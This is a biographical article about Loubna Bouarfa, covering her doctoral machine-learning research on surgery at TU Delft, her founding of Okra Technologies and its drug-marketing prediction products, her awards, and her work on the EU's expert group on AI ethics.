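# Loubna Bouarfa: from machine learning research to founding Okra Technologies

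## Education and doctoral research at TU Delft

Loubna Bouarfa is a Moroccan-born Dutch entrepreneur and researcher in machine learning, in which computer programs learn rules from data. She earned a doctorate at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands in 2012 and later founded Okra Technologies, a Cambridge company that sold AI predictions to drug makers. After Okra was sold in 2023, she became chair of the AI Innovation Board at Envision Pharma Group, a life-science services company, according to the Swiss Economic Forum's profile *Loubna Bouarfa*.

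### From Meknès to Delft

According to the curriculum vitae in her doctoral thesis, *Recognizing surgical patterns* (Bouarfa, 2012), Bouarfa finished secondary school in Meknès, Morocco, in 2000 with a baccalaureate in experimental science. TU Delft admitted her to its electrical engineering department the same year, and she began the bachelor's programme in September 2001 after a language course. She earned a master's degree in Media and Knowledge Engineering in October 2007. Her graduation project, under Inald Lagendijk, dealt with video fingerprinting, which identifies a piece of video by a compact signature computed from its content.

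In November 2007 she started doctoral work in Delft's biomechanical engineering laboratory under Jenny Dankelman and Pieter Jonker, with funding from the Dutch grant organisation STW. Gresham College's later profile, *Dr Loubna Bouarfa*, lists a "PhD in Machine Learning", and the Oxford Internet Institute's later profile lists a doctorate in machine learning for healthcare applications. *Proposition*, an article in the university newspaper Delta, placed the thesis in the Faculty of Mechanical, Maritime and Materials Engineering. Both descriptions fit, since the thesis applied machine learning to surgery in a department that worked on surgical technology.

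Much of the research depended on data shared by hospitals. Bouarfa spent three months at the Technical University of Munich, where a surgical research group gave her patient records, and one month at the research institute SINTEF in Trondheim, Norway, in the winter of 2011. A contact at SINTEF put her in touch with Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, which supplied the largest dataset in the thesis. The surgeon Laurents Stassen let her observe operations at the Reinier de Graaf hospital in Delft and shared video of them. She defended the thesis on 30 May 2012 and was due to start a research post at Imperial College London in June.

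Bouarfa's thesis opens by citing estimates that more than 1,700 patients die each year in the Netherlands from preventable surgical errors, and that preventable harm in surgery cost the country 161 million euros in 2004. Manufacturers reduce errors by standardising their processes, but surgery is harder to standardise because surgeons differ in skill and habit, and patients differ in anatomy. She proposed using the data that hospitals already collect before, during and after operations to make surgery more predictable. She pursued this in six studies, three of which had appeared in journals by the time of her defence. She listed the other three as submitted articles.

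### Predicting a difficult operation

The research uses pattern recognition throughout. In this branch of machine learning, an algorithm learns from past examples to sort new cases into classes or predict a value. Researchers describe each patient as a list of numbers, called features, and label each past patient with the known outcome. An algorithm uses these labelled examples to build a classifier, a rule that assigns a new patient to one of the classes. A very flexible rule can overfit, meaning that it fits chance details of the training examples and then fails on new patients, so researchers test a classifier on cases that were not used to build it.

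Chapter 3 applies this to keyhole gallbladder removal (laparoscopic cholecystectomy), in which the surgeon works through small cuts in the abdomen with long, thin instruments and a camera. The operation takes about an hour on average but can last from 20 minutes to five hours. If a hospital knew beforehand which operations would be hard, it could schedule more time, assign a more experienced team or plan open surgery from the start.

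Bouarfa and her co-authors used records of 337 patients operated on by 23 surgeons at a Munich hospital between 2005 and 2008. The features included the patient's sex, age, body mass index and any earlier upper abdominal surgery, along with the surgeon's identity and experience. The remaining features came from ultrasound scans and covered gallbladder inflammation, thickening of the gallbladder wall, and the number and size of the stones. After each operation, the surgeon rated it as easy (0) or complex (1), which gave 257 easy cases and 80 complex ones.

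The team compared four classifiers. The linear discriminant classifier separates the classes with a straight boundary, and the quadratic discriminant classifier uses a curved one. The Parzen classifier estimates how densely each class fills the region around a new case, and the support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The team tested them with ten-fold cross-validation, in which the data are split into ten equal parts and each part is used once to count the errors of a classifier trained on the other nine. The linear classifier misclassified 16% of cases, the support vector machine 17%, and the other two 19%. Bouarfa describes this as an accuracy of up to 83%.

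How good that result is depends on the mix of easy and complex cases. Labelling all 337 operations easy would have been right 76% of the time, which would leave a gain of only about seven percentage points. But Bouarfa writes that the team drew its training and test subsets with equal prior probabilities. If that means equal numbers of easy and complex cases, guessing would score 50% and the result is much stronger. The thesis does not make clear whether it does. The thesis also reports the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen easy case and a randomly chosen complex case in the right order, which does not depend on the mix. This was 84% for the support vector machine and 72% for the linear classifier, so the two differed more than their error rates suggest.

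To find out which features mattered, the team ranked them by how far apart the easy and complex groups lay on each, relative to the spread within the groups. They repeated the ranking 200 times, each time on a random 80% of the patients. Four features kept coming out on top:

- inflammation of the gallbladder
- a thickened gallbladder wall
- male sex
- a high body mass index

The surgeon's identity dominated the ranking from fifth place down. Bouarfa interprets this as bias in the labels, since surgeons disagree about what counts as complex. The same four features came first when the team repeated the ranking using only the patients of one highly experienced surgeon, which is fair evidence that they do not just reflect who did the scoring. They also match earlier clinical work. In one study of 418 patients that she cites, surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 55.4% of patients with inflammation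 and 4% of those without. The linear classifier made fewer errors with these four features alone than with all of them, although Bouarfa writes the reverse in the chapter's discussion. All the patients in her team's study came from one hospital, and the team did not test the classifier on patients from another.

### Inferring the steps of an operation

A single list of features is enough to describe a patient before surgery, but an operation unfolds over time. A sensor or camera can register which instrument the surgeon is using but not, directly, which step the operation has reached, and the same instrument may be used in several steps. *Discovery of high-level tasks in the operating room* (Bouarfa, Jonker and Dankelman, 2011) addressed this problem with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of observed signals. Chapter 4 of the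 thesis gives the details.

1. The hidden states are the steps of the operation. The team took five from the Reinier de Graaf hospital's protocol: freeing the tissue around the bile duct and artery, clipping and cutting them, detaching the gallbladder, packing it into a bag, and cleaning.
2. The observations are the instruments. Three cameras filmed ten operations, and the researchers marked by hand when each of ten instruments was in use. They then dropped the clock times and kept only the order in which instruments changed.
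3. Training estimates the probabilities. The model needs the chance that an operation starts in each step (π), the chance of passing from one step to another (A), and the chance of seeing each instrument during each step (B). The Baum-Welch algorithm adjusts A and B repeatedly to make the recorded sequences as probable as possible.
4. For a new operation, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path through the steps, given the whole sequence of instruments.

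For steps s₁, s₂, … and instruments o₁, o₂, …, the quantity that the Viterbi algorithm maximises is the product

π(s₁) · B(s₁, o₁) · A(s₁, s₂) · B(s₂, o₂) · A(s₂, s₃) · B(s₃, o₃) · …

In the model, the next step depends only on the current one. Surgeons use the clip applier only during clipping, so its use almost certainly identifies the step. Scissors are less informative alone, but their use right after clipping suggests the cutting step that follows it.

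The researchers trained the model on nine operations and tested it on the tenth, repeating this ten times. It identified the correct step 90% of the time. They also compared two ways of coding the instruments. One recorded every change at the instrument table, and the other recorded only what went through the main port, the opening for the surgeon's dominant hand. Precision, the share of the model's positive identifications that are correct, was 0.91 with the main-port data and 0.86 with the instrument-table data. But with the main-port data the model recognised the packing step only 37% of the time, mostly confusing it with detaching the gallbladder. Bouarfa attributes this to the small number of examples of the short steps.

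This was a pilot study of ten operations, and the 90% figure assumes perfect knowledge of which instrument is in use. The team had no real sensor data, so it simulated the two common faults of radio tags, missed readings and "ghost" readings of instruments that are not there, at rates from 10% to 90%. Both reduced accuracy significantly. Accuracy fell linearly as ghost readings increased, while the effect of missed readings depended on which instrument the system failed to detect. Bouarfa proposed first cleaning the signals with a second statistical model, a Bayesian network, but did not test this on real readings.

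Other researchers have since taken the problem further, mostly with different methods. At Delft, Meeuwsen, van Luyn and colleagues (2018) studied 40 keyhole hysterectomies in *Surgical phase modelling in minimal invasive surgery*, extending the work to another specialty as Bouarfa had recommended, but still marked instrument use by hand. Elsewhere, neural networks that work directly on video became the main approach. The review *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (2024) mainly credits them for progress after early classical machine learning had "limited success". By 2023 a commercial system from a Medtronic company could detect the transitions between phases of a keyhole gallbladder removal with 96% accuracy, according to *Automated analysis of intraoperative phase in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. This figure measures something different from Bouarfa's 90%,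 but the video system does not need anyone to mark the instruments first.

### Markers, logs and recovery times

Chapter 5 describes an attempt to replace the hand-marking. The team put coloured markers that can withstand sterilisation on the instruments and wrote software to follow the colours in the surgeon's video feed. The software computes the probability that each pixel belongs to a marker, groups the likely pixels into patches and follows each patch from frame to frame. When smoke or tissue hides a marker, a Kalman filter predicts its position from earlier movement for a few frames. In tests on ten minutes of video from animal trials, blue and green markers worked best. The software sometimes mistook body fat for yellow markers and could not distinguish red and pink markers from the abdomen. It processed 55 frames a second with one marker, fast enough for live use.

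In chapter 6, Bouarfa and Dankelman represented an operation as a string of letters, one for each instrument in order of use. They compared these strings using sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare DNA, which inserts gaps into strings until similar stretches line up. Aligning the logs of 26 gallbladder removals produced a consensus sequence that matched the main steps of the textbook procedure. Aligning a single log with the consensus then showed where that operation departed from the usual pattern. In the worked example, one extra run of letters corresponded to additional clipping and cutting of an artery, and an extra use of a suction device corresponded to bleeding after the gallbladder was out.

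All 26 operations contained outliers. Most such deviations are harmless variations, and the method does not distinguish them from complications or errors. Bouarfa reports no rate of correct detection, and she warns that the consensus changes as new logs are added.

The last study predicts how long patients stay in the recovery room. Vanderbilt's records covered 311,374 patients over ten years, but the team kept only 53,464 after removing cases with missing values, overnight stays and very short stays. It fitted a linear regression, which predicts the stay as a weighted sum of features. Guessing the mean stay for every patient gave an average error of about 80 minutes. Using ten features, including general anaesthesia, age and heart failure, reduced the error to 68 minutes, and adding the identities of surgeons and anaesthetists reduced it by another six. The thesis therefore reports an improvement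 of 12 to 18 minutes over guessing the mean. The remaining error was still more than an hour, and the model doesn't cover overnight stays, which a planner cannot identify in advance.

### The argument about randomised trials

In Chapter 2, Bouarfa argues more broadly that these methods can supply evidence where randomised controlled trials, medicine's usual standard, are a poor fit. These trials assign patients to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. She argues that nearly every part of this design is hard to apply to surgery. Patients and surgeons have preferences between operations and are reluctant to leave the choice to chance, especially when the result is permanent. Surgeons cannot be blinded to which operation they are performing, and patients usually find out. Many ethicists reject sham surgery, the equivalent of a placebo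 pill. Trials are also hard to time, because surgeons are still learning a new technique if the trial starts early, and the profession has already made up its mind if it starts late. In the literature she cites, randomised trials made up only 3.4% to 7% of publications in leading surgical journals.

Bouarfa's second, statistical argument is that trials estimate an average effect, while a surgeon treats one patient at a time, and the rare complications that an average hides are often what matters most. This argument is sound within limits. She also objects that the analysis of trials assumes bell-shaped data, which surgery often doesn't produce. This objection is weaker because a large trial compares group averages, which are roughly bell-shaped even when individual outcomes are not.

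Bouarfa writes that pattern recognition can start from existing records, flag outliers, and give a prediction for the individual patient. But she says it does not provide the same quality of evidence as a trial, and that any statistical approach, including pattern recognition, needs randomisation and blinding.

The concession is brief but important. A classifier trained on old records can estimate how an operation is likely to go for a particular patient, but it cannot by itself tell whether another operation would have gone better. Surgeons chose who received which treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. If surgeons reserve a new technique for their healthier patients, the records will make it look better than it is. Chapter 2 includes comparing new techniques with conventional ones among the tasks for pattern recognition, but none of the later chapters attempts it. They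 predict difficulty, the current step or the length of stay, and historical records are a reasonable basis for those predictions.

### Later accounts of the research

Public descriptions of Bouarfa's doctoral work have tended to overstate its results. AIMed's *Loubna Bouarfa*, a profile from her time as head of Okra, credits her with a system that follows surgeons' movements and "prevents error in real time". In the summary of her thesis, *Recognizing surgical patterns*, Bouarfa writes that the work "did not directly contribute to reduce errors and safety in the OR [operating room]", and TU Delft's online abstract repeats the sentence. She instead claims that the tools could support standardisation and planning, which might in turn reduce errors. AIMed does not name the project, so the profile could conceivably refer to later work, but the thesis is the obvious match.

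Two other accounts are more accurate. In *5 Q's for Loubna Bouarfa, CEO of OKRA*, Chivot mentions research into how AI could predict surgical error in real time, which is a fair description of the aim. Kent writes in *OKRA Technologies* that the doctorate focused on predicting surgical workflow and detecting anomalies in real time. The colour tracker ran in real time, in animals, but step recognition used hand-marked recordings. Outliers were identified only after the operation had ended, and detecting them during surgery was left to future work.

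Live assistance remained uncommon long afterwards. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2025) covered 28 studies on workflow recognition and guidance, six of which tested their models during operations. In Leiden University Medical Center's *Driving skills in the OR* (2025), researchers there said they were still working towards giving the surgical team feedback during a procedure. Bouarfa's thesis reports no system that was already preventing errors, which would have been well ahead of the field before she founded Okra.

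## The move into industry and Okra Technologies, 2012 to 2023

### Imperial College and the first industry jobs

Bouarfa took up the research post at Imperial College London's Hamlyn Centre, where she moved from surgical data to wearable sensors. In *Predicting Free-Living Energy Expenditure Using a Miniaturized Ear-Worn Sensor* (2014), Bouarfa, Atallah and colleagues tested whether a single motion sensor worn on the ear could estimate how much energy a person uses in a day. Doctors need that figure to manage a patient's weight and to assess some other conditions. The team built its model with healthy volunteers doing ten activities in a controlled setting. It then applied the model to a second group going about their normal lives and compared its estimates with those from doubly labelled water, the standard reference method. In this method, people drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen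 and oxygen, and the difference in how fast the two leave the body shows how much energy they have used.

The sensor's daily estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the reference, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Bouarfa and colleagues concluded that a model from the laboratory can predict energy use in everyday life. They tested it on a second group, a step further than the thesis's study of difficult gallbladder operations, whose patients all came from one hospital. But the reported p-value of 0.008 implies, on the usual test, that the second group had only about a dozen people. A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The abstract misstated the typical error, and the team published a correction in November 2014.

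Public profiles give no dates for her next jobs. According to Deloitte's *Winner profile*, she worked between Imperial and Okra as a research data scientist at Featurespace, which detects fraud from patterns in customers' behaviour. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists a senior consulting job at IMS Health, a firm that sold prescription and sales data to drug makers. The Oxford Internet Institute mentions only machine learning posts in start-ups and academia, which fits Featurespace and Imperial but leaves out IMS Health. The entry for her Okra directorship at Companies House, the UK's company register, names no employer but gives her occupation as "consultant", which is consistent with the IMS Health job.

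In New Electronics' *Precision medicine*, Bouarfa traces her move to industry to her doctorate, when she realised that AI "could have a much wider impact than in just research and publication". She did not think she could achieve what she wanted without her own company. This account shortens the sequence, since she held the Imperial post and at least one job at another company in between. Kent reports the more specific motive that AI could use existing data to improve outcomes for patients without the wait for a long clinical trial. Bouarfa often returned to that idea when she talked about Okra.

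### The founding date

Companies House gives 14 July 2015 as Okra Technologies' date of incorporation. Several accounts give 2016 instead, including Gresham College's profile and an interview with Okra director Rasim Shah for Buvailo's *Demystifying the Role of Artificial Intelligence in The Life Sciences*.

The later date, 2016, seems to come from Bouarfa's appointment as a director. She joined the board on 1 February 2016, while Jeroen Prins is the only director listed from the day of incorporation in 2015. Deloitte also dates the company to 2015, and The Org lists her as chief executive from that year. The register does not record who had the idea or when work began, so the six-month gap before she joined the board is no reason to doubt that she founded the company.

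### How the platform worked

Okra's main customers were drug companies, which wanted to know which patients might benefit from a drug, where those patients lived and which doctors to approach. As Bouarfa described the platform to Kent in mid-2019, it joined three kinds of data:

- open data on health and the environment from different countries
- the client's own data
- data from third parties, which Okra obtained through licences and partnerships

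She told Chivot that the sources included electronic medical records, biobanks (collections of biological samples held for research), and sales and market figures. She said the patient data was anonymised at the source.

Okra combined the data on a disease, its patients and the country, then trained a model on it. The model learned from past patients to predict outcomes for new ones, such as how likely a patient was to respond to a treatment. The platform also made regional predictions, such as how many people in an area would need a treatment over the next 12 months, and why. With environmental data, a company could direct medicines for illnesses that heat makes worse to areas where a heatwave was forecast. Users typed questions in ordinary language, such as which doctors in a local NHS commissioning group prescribed a given treatment, and the platform gave reasons for each suggestion.

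Bouarfa did not say in these interviews which algorithms the platform used. The closest thing to a technical account is a conference abstract on a different problem. In *Predicting stability outcomes for fostered children using machine learning*, Pan and Bouarfa (2018) applied Okra's approach to foster care, where social workers want early warning that a placement may break down. They calculated 368 features for each past placement and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. They set follow-up periods of up to two years but predicted stability only at two months.

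Bouarfa told Chivot that this tool, then a prototype, gave risk scores for two months, five months and a year, and the factors behind each score. Warning signs included a family's placements lasting 12 days on average, or its first incident with a child tending to come within a month. A social worker could then offer support or move the child. Bouarfa called such intervention "validated", but the results field of the published abstract is blank, so there is no figure for how often the warnings were right.

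### Finding the doctors who prescribe an older drug

In one example she gave Kent, a drug company uses the platform to find out where to supply a new treatment. The platform looks for areas where doctors still prescribe an older drug instead of the new one. It flags these areas to the company, with advice on how to reach the doctors, what message to use and what clinical evidence exists about the region. The company then contacts the doctors, who may switch their patients to the new drug.

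Finding the areas is easy because it takes little more than prescription counts. The example depends on the assumption that the new drug is better for the patients in those areas. Doctors may have kept to the older drug because it costs less, or because many of their patients have other conditions that make the new one riskier, and prescription counts cannot distinguish these reasons from habit. Knowing whether the flag helps patients requires comparing the two drugs, usually in a trial.

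Okra later sold this kind of analysis as separate products. In Buvailo's *Shaping European Life Sciences with AI* (2020), Bouarfa described two of them. FieldFocus ranks surgeries and hospitals for sales representatives and suggests what to discuss, through which channel and why. MedCompass does a similar job for medical science liaisons, the company scientists who talk to leading doctors about a drug. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Okra added a feature to FieldFocus that let sales teams report changes in their access to doctors. The system also used Covid-19 statistics and data on disease and demographics to find regions with many patients in critical condition.

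A third product, ValueScope, predicts the price of a new drug years before launch. It also predicts how negotiations will go with bodies such as NICE in the UK, which assess whether a drug is worth its cost. According to pharmaphorum's *Okra says AI-based drug price predictor is 90% accurate*, Okra built it from data on more than 1,700 drugs launched in Europe and reported accuracy above 90% after a test in Germany. As with the thesis's gallbladder classifier, this figure is hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would do. Pharmaphorum doesn't report that, or how close a predicted price had to be to count as correct.

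Bouarfa told New Electronics that tracking outcomes would let health care move away from rewarding the volume of treatment. Yet the benefits she reported for FieldFocus were shorter planning time and higher sales. She gave no figures on patients' health, though selling more of a better drug can improve it. She told Chivot that the technology could produce predictions for an individual patient, but that clients received them in aggregate and a version for direct use in care was still in development.

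### Reasons for each suggestion

Okra marketed its software as explainable AI, meaning that users can inspect the reasons for its predictions. Bouarfa called it the opposite of "black-box AI", whose workings users cannot see. She argued that people tend to ignore a system that only gives instructions, and are more willing to follow one that also gives reasons. St John's Innovation Centre, the Cambridge business centre where Okra had its offices, quotes her as saying that Okra's "primary objective" was explainable AI that puts the user at the centre. Shah similarly told Buvailo that users can stay in control only if they understand what the system gives them.

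Shah's point is more convincing. If a sales representative sees that a hospital ranks high because of last year's prescriptions, but knows that its main prescriber has since left, they can overrule the ranking. Trust is a less reliable goal, because a plausible reason can also persuade someone to follow a wrong suggestion. Explanations are also limited to identifying the data that raised or lowered a prediction, which may differ from what makes a patient recover.

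### Patients for Patients and the shortage of data

The project closest to Bouarfa's aim of tailoring treatment to each person was Patients for Patients, which won her a European innovator award in 2017. According to María Hammer's profile for that award, the project combined data from hospitals, insurers and drug companies to find patients with unmet needs and pick the most suitable treatment for each. The platform would use those patients' responses to improve its later suggestions.

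Bouarfa told Hammer that clinical patient data were very difficult to access in Europe and that this had held the project back. She hoped the award would raise public awareness, and compared sharing data to donating organs. During the Covid-19 restrictions, she told Kumar in *This entrepreneur says AI can take better care of your health* that Europe still had too little data that fitted its own patients, and that it had to fix this before AI could spread through its health systems. Later profiles of Okra do not mention Patients for Patients, and there is no sign that it reached patients.

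Her comparison with organ donation captures the benefit to strangers and the need for public goodwill. It fits less well in other respects, because a donated organ goes to one patient, while a company can copy data, reuse them for other purposes and profit from them. On privacy, Bouarfa told Kumar that anonymisation was possible, and she told Buvailo that health care could adopt technology quickly without giving up privacy. But personalised treatment requires detailed records. The patient-level system she described to Chivot would use demographics, location and, where available, a genetic profile. The more of these details a record holds, the fewer people it could describe, and the easier it is to identify the patient without a name.

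### Outliers and the case against drug trials

Bouarfa linked Okra's purpose to outliers. Her thesis had used the word for departures from the usual course of an operation, but in New Electronics she applied it to people. She said that Okra "doesn't believe in outliers" because everyone is one, and argued that health care treats patients as if they were average. She repeated her thesis's objection that trials measure an average effect, and added that researchers exclude patients they fear would bias the result, such as a person with diabetes, although people with diabetes may well need the drug once it is on sale.

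Bouarfa went further when she told Chivot that strictly designed trials give biased answers, because so many connected factors affect health, from a patient's psychological state to the clinician's skill. She said AI offered a "much more accurate way to validate medical treatments" under real conditions.

The complaint about exclusion has merit. If a trial admits no one with diabetes, its result doesn't show how the drug works in people with diabetes, and their doctors have to guess. But leaving people out only limits who the result applies to, and doesn't bias the comparison among those who took part. Researchers can also admit a wider range of patients and still assign treatments at random.

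Her point about the many factors works against her conclusion. In a large enough trial, chance assignment spreads clinicians' skill, patients' state of mind and everything else roughly evenly between the groups, including factors that nobody has measured. Routine records lack this protection. Suppose that two drugs work equally well, that 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover on either one, and that doctors mostly give the new drug to the mild cases:

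| | New drug | Older drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 320 of 400 recover | 80 of 100 recover |
| Severe cases | 40 of 100 recover | 160 of 400 recover |
| All cases | 360 of 500 recover (72%) | 240 of 500 recover (48%) |

The new drug looks 24 percentage points better, although it is no better. An analyst who knows how severe each case was can compare mild cases with mild and severe with severe, and the difference disappears. If the records leave out severity, or doctors chose treatments based on an impression they never wrote down, collecting more records of the same kind will not remove the difference.

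Bouarfa's thesis had accepted that pattern recognition needs randomisation too, but she did not mention this to Chivot or New Electronics. She did tell Buvailo, however, that European decision-makers should use correlation "together with causality". She also made a narrower claim to Chivot, that Okra could help to validate treatments already on the market. This is easier to defend, because once a drug is on sale, researchers can use records to see how it is used in patients whom the trials excluded, and to identify questions to test in new trials.

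One of her own examples, an Okra system for recruiting trial patients, itself learned from trial data. If a man with cancer was responding badly to chemotherapy, the system could flag him for a study because he resembled patients who had done well in the trial.

### The claim about bias

New Electronics also reports that Okra put much effort into avoiding bias by race, gender, sexuality and disease. Bouarfa told the magazine that the system "does not prejudice a person with multiple health issues". A fair test would take patients who were not in the model's training data and compare its errors for those with one illness and those with several. No such published evaluation is easy to find. The one readily available study of an Okra system is the foster-care abstract, which does not cover illness and reports no results.

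Such a test would be useful because a model learns from similar past cases, and a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses has few of them. In her doctoral work, Bouarfa had blamed a shortage of examples for her model's poor recognition of the packing step. Including everyone in the data helps but doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for everyone. Records also reflect past treatment decisions, so if doctors seldom gave a new drug to people with several illnesses, a model has little data for predicting how such people would respond. Okra may have dealt with these problems, but the public evidence that it did consists of Bouarfa's own statements.

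### Funding, clients and the sale

Okra raised its Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of investment, in 2018. Kent puts it at £4.2m. Shah told Buvailo that Okra raised £3m in March 2018, while Seedtable, a start-up database, lists $4.2m as the amount Okra had raised. A pound was worth about $1.40 at the time, so £3m was about $4.2m, and Kent's figure is probably the dollar amount with the wrong currency sign. The company changed its structure around the same time. The earliest directors listed at Companies House for a holding company, Okra Holdings, were appointed on 22 February 2018, and three new directors joined Okra Technologies the next day. Bouarfa joined the holding company's board in November 2019.

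The American drug company Bristol Myers Squibb began working with Okra in the UK in 2018, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *OKRA.ai Extends Collaboration with Bristol Myers Squibb* (2022), and took the system into new markets in 2021. Okra opened an office in Leiden in 2018. By mid-2019 it was working with three global drug companies, Bouarfa told Kent, though she could not name them. That year Okra also became a partner of Veeva, which makes software that drug companies use to manage their contacts with doctors. The partnership put Okra's suggestions inside a program that sales teams already used.

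Deloitte (2022) ranked Okra ninth among the UK's fastest-growing technology companies. Its revenue had grown by 4,227% over three years, to about 43 times the first year's figure. Deloitte did not publish the amount, but entrants needed revenue of at least £41,000 in the first year, so Okra's latest figure must have been at least about £1.8m. Such a high growth rate usually reflects a small starting point. The company had just over 30 employees that year.

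On 7 February 2023, Business Weekly's *Envision Pharma Group acquires Cambridge artificial intelligence company* (2023) reported that Envision had bought Okra for an undisclosed sum. Without the price, outsiders cannot tell how well the investors did or how much of the value lay in the software. According to the company register, Bouarfa and the three other directors had resigned from both Okra Technologies and the holding company on 6 February, and Joshua Korth had joined both boards the same day. Envision said that Okra's AI would strengthen what it offered drug companies, and that Okra's staff of around 30 would bring its own headcount to more than 1,400. Bouarfa joined Envision's executive leadership team.

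## Honours, public appointments and posts since the sale

Most of Bouarfa's public recognition dates from when she headed Okra. The table lists her five main honours. The field sizes come from Gresham College, except the Forbes figure, which comes from a copy of the magazine's note *Top 50 women in tech 2018 the methodology* (2018).

| Year | Honour | Given by | Size of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
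| 2017 | Innovators Under 35 Europe | MIT Technology Review, Spanish edition | More than 1,000 nominees |
| 2018 | Europe's Top 50 Women in Tech | Forbes | Hundreds of candidates |
| 2019 | CEO of the Year | Cambridge Independent | Six finalists |
| 2019 | Best Female-Led Startup | StartUp Europe Awards | 70 start-ups from 20 countries |
| 2022 | European Young Leaders | Friends of Europe | Not reported |

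### What the honours were for

The 2017 award recognised Patients for Patients, the project to match people with treatments. Hammer, writing on the award's website, attributes the award to the Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review. Gresham College, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Swiss Economic Forum name only the magazine. They also leave out "Europe", which makes the regional award sound worldwide.

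One juror, Koenraad Debackere, a University of Louvain professor who specialises in innovation management, summed up the project as "Ambition, attitude, experience and depth". He also told Hammer that it had a clear value proposition, focused on patients and the right institutions, and took account of the need for scale. Debackere was judging a plan, and Hammer calls the platform a breakthrough but mentions no patient it had helped. Gresham College's later statement that the award was for using AI "to save lives" therefore describes an aim.

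Forbes published its European list first, with lists for the United States and the world to follow, according to Coding Girls' *An Overview of Forbes' Top Women in Tech*. Forbes did not rank the 50 women but grouped them as moguls, founders, engineers, innovators and "warriors". Gresham College says that Forbes chose Bouarfa for setting up an AI company in a competitive and heavily regulated market. Forbes's researchers looked at companies, universities, patent filings and the award lists of more than two dozen technology and science associations. An earlier award can bring a candidate to the attention of the next panel, so honours chosen this way are not fully independent of each other.

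Bouarfa won CEO of the Year in the Science and Technology Awards, which the Cambridge Independent, a local newspaper, announced on 30 October 2019. The award recognised her leadership in getting drug companies to adopt Okra's software. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Award-winning ventures* (2019), there were 15 categories, two of which, including hers, were for individuals. Healx, which looks for rare disease treatments among already approved drugs, won AI Company of the Year.

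The StartUp Europe prize, by contrast, went to Okra. It was one of five prizes, each in a different category, given in a special edition of the awards on social impact. Gresham College writes that Okra beat 70 start-ups, but it is unclear whether all 70 competed for the female-led prize or were spread over the five categories. An even spread would mean Okra had about 14 competitors. Tech Talks, a podcast that had featured Okra, quotes Bouarfa's response to the award: "AI is here and already having a great impact".

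The Brussels think tank Friends of Europe selected Bouarfa as a European Young Leader and lists her in *Meet the new EYL40 Class of 2022!* The Oxford Internet Institute also dates her selection to 2022, but Gresham College dates it to 2021. Friends of Europe is the better authority on its own programme, though it may have told her of her selection in 2021. The programme is more a network than a prize for finished work, and connects young leaders from the EU, the United Kingdom and the Western Balkans across professions and political views. Her class included the mayor of Sarajevo, a co-founder of the second-hand clothing marketplace Vinted and the Olympic swimmer Katinka Hosszú. Gresham College says she was selected for her contribution to Europe's agenda on health care and AI.

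TechTarget's *Envision Pharma Group Acquires OKRA.ai* also mentions a listing in Deloitte's Fast 50 Women in Leadership for 2022. According to Deloitte, Okra had equal numbers of men and women that year, both across its staff and among its engineers. Bouarfa said achieving this balance was worth the effort "even if it means interviewing 200 people for one role".

### The EU expert group

In 2018 Bouarfa joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. The call for members was open from 9 March to 9 April, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission chose 52 people, 30 men and 22 women, from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*.

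*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) announced the appointments on 14 June 2018. The European Commission asked the group to draft ethics guidelines and recommend how Europe should handle the medium- and long-term challenges and opportunities of AI. The group could not make law, but its recommendations would inform new policy, the evaluation of legislation and a new digital strategy.

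It produced its main documents over the next two years:

- The ethics guidelines, in April 2019, set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. These are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.
- The policy and investment recommendations followed on 26 June 2019. The European Commission counts 33 of them, aimed at sustainability, growth, competitiveness and inclusion. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that they called for governance based on risk and a full survey of the European laws that already applied. On the same day the group began a trial in which companies could test its checklist for trustworthy AI.
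- The last document, on AI in health care, manufacturing and government, came out on 23 July 2020, shortly after the final version of the checklist.

Deloitte describes Bouarfa's membership as a "two-year stint" from 2018, which fits these dates. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, she helped the Commission and member states draft ethical guidelines from 2018 to 2021. The group had finished its guidelines by April 2019, so if those dates are right, the later years must refer to something else.

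Accounts of her part differ mainly in emphasis. In mid-2019 Kent described her role as contributing to the guidelines, particularly on the boundaries AI should respect, and working on control of bias and on Europe's competitiveness. The Oxford Internet Institute says she focused particularly on "achieving competitive business impact with AI". The conference organiser Webit also mentions health care in a speaker profile written while she was still a member. Deloitte says her contributions helped shape the guidelines, and the start-up conference Arctic15 calls her a "pivotal member".

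All of these are profiles of Bouarfa or articles based on interviews with her. The Commission credits the documents to the group as a whole, so no passage can be attributed to her individually. Two of the seven requirements, transparency and fairness, were also themes of Okra's marketing, but this is poor evidence that she was responsible for them, because any panel on AI ethics would probably have covered both.

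She has publicly described only one specific point, the definition of AI. She told Deloitte that the group had agreed that AI systems "are those that have a high degree of autonomy". Under a strict reading of that definition, Okra's FieldFocus might not have counted as AI, because it suggested which doctors to visit but left the decision to the sales representative.

Her position also involved a tension common to such groups, because a founder who sells AI knows what a rule would cost and whether engineers could follow it, but also stands to gain from lighter rules or more public investment. According to *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022), the selection criteria for people who applied in a personal capacity included having no circumstances that could lead to a conflict of interest. By the end, 23 of the group's 50 members came from industry, short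 of a majority, while 17 came from academia and ten from civil society and public bodies.

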